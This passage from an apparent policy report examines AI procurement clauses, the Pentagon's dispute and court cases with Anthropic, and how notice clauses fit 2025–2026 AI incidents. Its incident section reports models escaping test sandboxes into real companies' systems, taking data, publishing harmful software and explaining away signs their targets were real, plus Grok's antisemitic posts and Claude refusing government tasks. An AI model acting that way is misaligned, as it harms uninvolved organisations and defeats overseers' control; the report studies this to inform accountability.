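Strict data rules can make safety monitoring harder. The March draft allowed people to read government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents. A developer whose staff review flagged prompts for signs of misuse might have broken that rule, depending on how an agency read "incident". Under the final clause, the activity record also covers access by human reviewers if the system records it, so an agency can see when someone has viewed its data.

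### The first weeks of use

GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officials may add it to existing ones. Wiley reported that GSA planned to include it in an update to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. In March, Baker Botts had described a 60-day period for companies on the Schedule to accept such an update or lose their place. If GSA kept to that date and the 60-day period, vendors have until early January 2027 to decide.

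The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said in October that the final version contained many improvements but that several parts could still keep companies out of the federal market. No public example appears to exist yet of a developer leaving that market because of the clause, an agency suspending a model under it, or a vendor giving seven-day notice of weaker safeguards. Such notices may not become public.

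Direct sales offer the best chance of an early effect, because the company bound by the new clause would also be able to change the model. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, which GSA approved in April, contains no promise about the model's behaviour. If an agency's order under it included the clause, OpenAI would have to report weaker safeguards and help the agency run its tests.

The clause has also begun to attract interest outside government. In November Zava recommended that private companies copy its structure when they renew AI contracts, particularly the trial period and the right to test the product they actually use, but cautioned that they may not have GSA's bargaining power. If a vendor won't accept the whole clause, a company could still ask it to share the developer's retirement notice as soon as it arrives.

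## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop two limits on use

GSA dropped its ban on refusals before the clause took effect, but the Defense Department pressed a similar demand much further. Early in 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

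### A $200 million agreement with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms.

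Those companies had accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude might identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike on its own.

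Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, because it could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model running on the department's systems. The department had accepted the limits for some time, and while they were in force, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

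Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone-location records and then use AI to work out the daily habits of everyone in a city.

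In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too risky to use.

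Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. By then Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The orders and the designations

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to write its advertisements to give up one or the other.

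Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

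Another objection in the memo was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. News reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) on the news blog Bot Mutiny. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

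Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to contest the two designations in separate courts. It challenged the one made under section 3252, a law on national-security systems, in a federal trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The other was made under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Congress requires challenges under that section to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

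Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

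| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must the risk involve? | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation of a product's function, even with good motives |
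| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated against public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Could milder measures have worked? | The record shows no real consideration of any | The department could choose a clean break |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |

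The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code from a hostile supplier, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Section 4713 is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny the government some function. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but considered them irrelevant, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252.

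The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that it could, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to Anthropic's control over training, since the department cannot keep using an old model indefinitely. It also noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once.

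At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If opacity and trained refusals are enough for a designation, most large developers could receive one.

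Each court could draw on Michael's memo when considering the free speech claim, because it listed both the contract terms Anthropic refused and the company's conduct in the press. Lin could also draw on Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The announcements came the day after Amodei's public refusal, before the department had done the paperwork for a designation. This evidence makes retaliation a credible explanation, although Anthropic's refusal of the terms was plainly part of the cause.

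Lin also found procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered, but Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters. The department's rules also require its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She read "manipulate" in the statute as meaning deliberate deception because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". On that reading, the statute would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the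 majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe different threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018, a small sample, in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

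The section 4713 designation stands for now, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal it.

The surviving designation lets the department exclude Claude from its own contracts and from subcontractors' work on them. It does not stop the boot manufacturer from using Claude for advertisements. But lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may drop them just to avoid having to prove that it keeps its military work separate.

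### Who should decide what the military may do

The department's case rests on the need for certainty. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If a warship faced more incoming drones than its crew could assess one by one, the crew could not wait for a supplier in San Francisco to decide whether an automated defence counts as autonomous warfare. The two sides could also agree on a limit and still dispute what it covers, because "mass surveillance" has no obvious threshold.

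Another argument concerns accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the department in that court. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

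Anthropic's side does not dispute that the department can choose another supplier, but objects to punishment that reaches beyond the contract. A supplier that states its terms openly and offers to help with the handover leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. If the buyer can then damage the supplier's business with other customers, suppliers can no longer freely refuse the buyer's terms. Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and 149 former judges.

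The department replied that declining to buy Claude would not remove it from products made by contractors and their suppliers. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with that, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that checking every contractor's use would be slow and uncertain. The need for certainty is a good reason to keep Claude out of military systems if the two sides cannot agree on terms, but it doesn't justify a boycott covering unrelated business. The government conceded in Lin's court that no statute authorised such a boycott.

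### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts OpenAI published allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. In early March OpenAI added wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its safety filters and provide the models only through the cloud.

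OpenAI's term on weapons depends on rules the government can change. If the department stopped requiring human control over a certain weapon, the term would no longer bar OpenAI's model from directing it, whereas Anthropic's ban would still have applied. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, but his criticism fits the weapons term better than OpenAI's control of its filters, which could stop some requests.

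Less is public about the other two companies. Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Google's agreement reportedly includes wording that the company's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. All three developers therefore appear to have accepted the principle that Anthropic rejected, though OpenAI and Google obtained wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

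### Limits on use are different from safety tests

Anthropic's two limits restricted what the customer could do with Claude. They did not require anyone to test the model or make it behave more safely, and the department did not demand that Anthropic skip any tests. Before the department approves a new Claude model, department staff and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic answers questions and requests but does not run or supervise these evaluations, according to the Northern District of California.

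Testing could still help resolve the dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic opposed them partly because Claude was unreliable, so the two sides could in principle have agreed on a trial and a maximum error rate, for instance for mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one. No such test could settle the dispute over surveillance, because more accurate tracking would make the threat to privacy worse.

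Like GSA's March draft, a contract allowing all lawful uses would not by itself remove refusals Claude learned in training. The government's lawyers acknowledged this problem when they said Anthropic might alter a model's behaviour regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin read this as conceding that accepting the terms in February would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, had a more ordinary version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and the refusals were fixed without anyone designating the company a security risk.

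### How much pressure a buyer can apply

The agreement gave the department only part of its leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that revenue would have come from other customers. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A bank or a city that drops a vendor cannot order thousands of other companies to drop it too.

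The department's demand for fewer limits got further in the four-step test than most of the safety demands described so far. It reached the developer directly, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations. The threats seem to have achieved less, since Anthropic kept the last two limits and the department turned to other suppliers. The department's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

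The dispute may have more effect on developers that have not yet set their own limits. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. A developer could still negotiate in private, but outsiders would then find it harder to learn which limits it had asked for and which it had given up.

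Constantin describes a presidential memo from June that bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on without the government's prior approval. This would protect soldiers from a tool that suddenly stops working. But a developer that discovered its model was giving dangerous answers might have to wait for permission to correct it.

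## Whether notice clauses covered the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

A notice clause helps a buyer only if the event fits the clause's definition of an incident. Four events from 2025 and 2026 are useful test cases because each began in a different place: at a developer's supplier, in a public chatbot, inside safety tests, and on the computers of a company's own engineers.

### Who told whom

OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to track use of the website where business customers manage their access to its models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) puts the discovery a day earlier. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and gave it the affected data on 25 November.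 The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, answers or passwords.

OpenAI published its account the next day, while it was still notifying the affected organisations and users, so some of them may have read about the breach in the press first.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Four days later xAI apologised on X. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had led the bot to echo users' extremist posts, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. Business customers could read that explanation on X, but there is no public sign that xAI sent them a separate notice.

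On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After that disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the connection was open. One model took data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published harmful software that 15 real systems installed.

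Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July. It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's customers learned of the intrusions from the public post or from coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August Anthropic found another incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and in September it reported that it had notified everyone affected. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

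Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the company's incident report, attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance told users that it had suspended withdrawals and would cover all losses. The update did not mention the AI tool, which users learned about when Binance published the incident report on 3 November. Abu Dhabi's financial regulator was in close contact with Binance by 30 October, according to *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach* (Ata, 2026).

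### Which clauses would have required notice

The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after every event except the theft, and Binance was not selling AI to a federal agency. The table therefore shows hypothetical cases in which a buyer had the clause in its contract with the company involved, or was a bank covered by DORA. For the theft, the hypothetical case is the same attack on a firm serving the buyer.

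| Event | Developer's standard terms | EU model clauses | GSA clause | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel breach | Doubtful, because the data described account holders | No, because the AI system had no fault | Only if the account records count as government data | Help with the incident, but no general duty to give notice |
| Grok's posts | No, because no personal data leaked | Only if the buyer's own system needed correcting | Yes, if the same change reached the agency's version | Probably not, unless the bank had set targets for behaviour |
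| Intrusions during tests | No, because no customer data was involved | No, because they happened outside the buyer's system | No, because the model on sale had not changed | No |
| Theft using an AI tool | Only if personal data leaked | No, unless the buyer's own system needed correcting | Only if the attack caused a material violation, such as exposing government data | Yes, from a licensed exchange to its supervisor and affected clients |

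**Mixpanel.** OpenAI's data-processing addendum covers personal data that OpenAI handles for a customer, such as a patient's name in a prompt. OpenAI could argue that the addendum does not cover the names and email addresses of the customer's staff who hold accounts, because those are OpenAI's own business records.

The timing would also have favoured OpenAI. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 12 November if it ran from Mixpanel's discovery on 9 November, but on 28 November if it ran from 25 November, when OpenAI received the data. OpenAI published two days before the later date. European regulators generally treat a company as aware of a breach once its processor has told it, so a supplier can take more than two weeks to report a breach without making its customer miss the customer's own deadline. However, OpenAI does not give the date of Mixpanel's first warning, which could have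 started the 72 hours sooner.

**Grok.** Of the four clauses, only the GSA's has a term that fits an update like xAI's, a duty to report weaker safeguards. That duty applies only if the change affects the product the agency uses. According to xAI, the fault was in the bot on X, so an agency that reached the model through its own software might not have been entitled to notice, though it would still have wanted xAI to confirm that its version was unaffected.

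DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms either data or the firm's services. A chatbot that insults a bank's customers clearly harms a service, but it is hard to say that it compromises security. If the chatbot supported a critical function and the contract set a limit on abusive answers, the supplier would still have to report anything likely to make the chatbot exceed that limit.

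**The tests.** Ordinary breach clauses could apply to the victims' customers. A company whose user records Claude had copied might owe its own clients notice under their contracts or under data-protection law. It could not give that notice until it learned of the intrusion, which happened only when Anthropic called. Anthropic's customers had no comparable claim because the test systems had no access to their data.

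**Binance.** A theft on this scale from a licensed exchange would be a major incident under DORA, and the exchange would have to report it to its supervisor and inform clients whose money was affected. Binance was probably outside DORA at the time because it had missed the 30 June deadline for an EU licence, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. DORA would require the same notice if no AI had been involved and the attackers had hijacked an ordinary administration program.

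### Faults that appear outside the customer's product

It is sensible to tie notice to the customer's data and systems because the customer can then act on the warning, such as by changing passwords or telling clients. A hospital drafting letters with Claude was in no danger from a badly configured security test. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to attack anything, and its released models have safeguards that the tested ones lacked.

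But customers were using some of the same models. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one test. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour in the real world. Even so, a company that lets Mythos 5 operate software on its network would have good reason to move to a newer version or restrict the model's access. No clause in the table would have required anyone to give the company those figures.

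The GSA clause does not cover this case because its seven-day notice period starts only when there is a change. Anthropic had discovered something about Mythos 5 that its pre-release checks had missed, but the model, which was already on sale, had not become more reckless since an agency bought it. A buyer would need to respond in much the same way to a discovery like this as to a change in the model.

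A developer can also change how it classifies an event. In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault was in how people had set up the tests. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. If a contract required notice of "misaligned behaviour", Anthropic could have said in July, in good faith, that it had none to report.

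Some laws require developers to report such events to officials. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency-services office. Neither law gives business customers a right to see the reports. Among contracts, the Australian government's template probably comes closest to covering them, since it provides for notice of AI incidents and hazards, but a vendor using Claude would have learned of the intrusions only from the public post.

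### What buyers did afterwards

OpenAI, a developer acting as a buyer, responded most firmly. It removed Mixpanel from its services, ended the relationship, began wider security reviews of its other suppliers, and raised its requirements for all of them. Anthropic set conditions that outside testing partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In both cases the company making the demand dealt directly with the company that had to change, and could take its business elsewhere.

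Anthropic also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. This is more outside scrutiny than any contract discussed so far provides, but customers didn't obtain it by contract and have no say in its scope.

Federal buyers reacted inconsistently to Grok's posts. On 14 July 2025, six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as its agreement with Anthropic. WIRED reported in August that GSA had dropped xAI from a planned group of AI offers after the posts. Later that month, it reported that the White House had told GSA to restore Grok as soon as possible. In September, GSA announced that it would offer Grok for 42 cents per agency.

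Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Defense Department's award, and advocacy groups led by Public Citizen asked OMB to keep Grok out of federal use. xAI said it had removed the faulty code and would publish Grok's new instructions. None of the public accounts describes GSA asking xAI for a promise about Grok's behaviour in return for letting it back in. The pause could have been a good time to get one, because xAI wanted the business and had just admitted a fault.

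There is no public record of a customer suspending its use of Claude, renegotiating its contract or asking for new terms because of the intrusions during tests. This is weak evidence that none did, since companies seldom announce such talks and some contracts forbid disclosing them. The improvements Anthropic described to its training, monitoring and test environments may protect customers better than a notice would, but customers could not enforce them.

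Binance's customers acted fastest, withdrawing $5 billion by 2 November (Popowicz, 2026, *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist*). They were reacting to the theft, not to the AI tool, and a deposit is much easier to move than a product is to switch from one model to another. A software firm that has spent a year adapting its product to Claude is more likely to wait for an explanation.

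### What a clause on model misbehaviour would have to say

A buyer that wants to hear about events like the test intrusions needs a clause that follows the model instead of the buyer's data. In plain words, it might read:

> The developer will tell the customer if a model the customer uses has entered or damaged someone else's computer systems, or taken someone else's data, without that person's permission. This applies wherever it happened, including in the developer's own tests. The developer will send the first notice within five days of having good reason to believe that it happened, even if the cause is still unclear. The notice will name the affected versions, describe the behaviour in general terms, and explain which safeguards would stop it in the customer's product. The developer will send a correction if its assessment changes. A vendor that receives a notice will pass it on within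 two working days. The customer may suspend the model without penalty while it runs its own tests.

A developer could meet this duty with one bulletin emailed to every business customer, which would cost far less than thousands of individual notices.

On Anthropic's timetable, the notice would have been due on 29 July, only one day before the company published its account. The clause would have helped mainly by giving customers details about versions and safeguards, by telling them of the correction two months later, and by reaching those who buy through a vendor and don't read Anthropic's research posts.

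The draft does not cover Grok's posts, because the bot did not break into anything. A buyer could extend it to seriously offensive or dangerous output, but all chatbots produce some, so the parties would have to agree on a rate or limit the duty to notify to faults caused by a change. The draft also does not cover the Binance theft, in which people misused the tool, because an ordinary security clause is a better place for that.

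One reasonable objection from developers would be the number of possible notices. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, but the full search found only the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A clause triggered by suspicion alone would send the customer too many false alarms, so the draft requires a real effect on somebody else. Under that limit, the customer would never hear about a model that tried to break out of its test environment but was contained.

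A more troubling objection is that the clause gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its first three because it chose to search after OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the January incident only while gathering transcripts for METR. A developer that had never searched would have had nothing to report and would still have complied with the draft. The buyer could also ask for regular reviews of test records, and could agree not to claim damages for incidents the developer reports on time. But the buyer can't easily tell a thorough review from a careless one, so it would probably need an outside body to check the reviews.

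Early notice can also harm the victims. On 29 July Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations, and a bulletin to thousands of companies would soon have become public. The draft requires only a general description, so the developer can leave out names and methods. It could also allow a short delay while a victim repairs its systems, but the delay would need a fixed end so that a developer could not postpone an embarrassing notice indefinitely.

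Finally, a contract may be the wrong way to require notice. The companies whose systems Claude entered were not necessarily Anthropic's customers, and a clause in another company's contract would not have helped them. Published reports are available to customers and non-customers alike, and Anthropic published much more than the draft would require. But developers can stop publishing unless a law requires it. Such a law could cover every developer, including those whose customers have no bargaining power.
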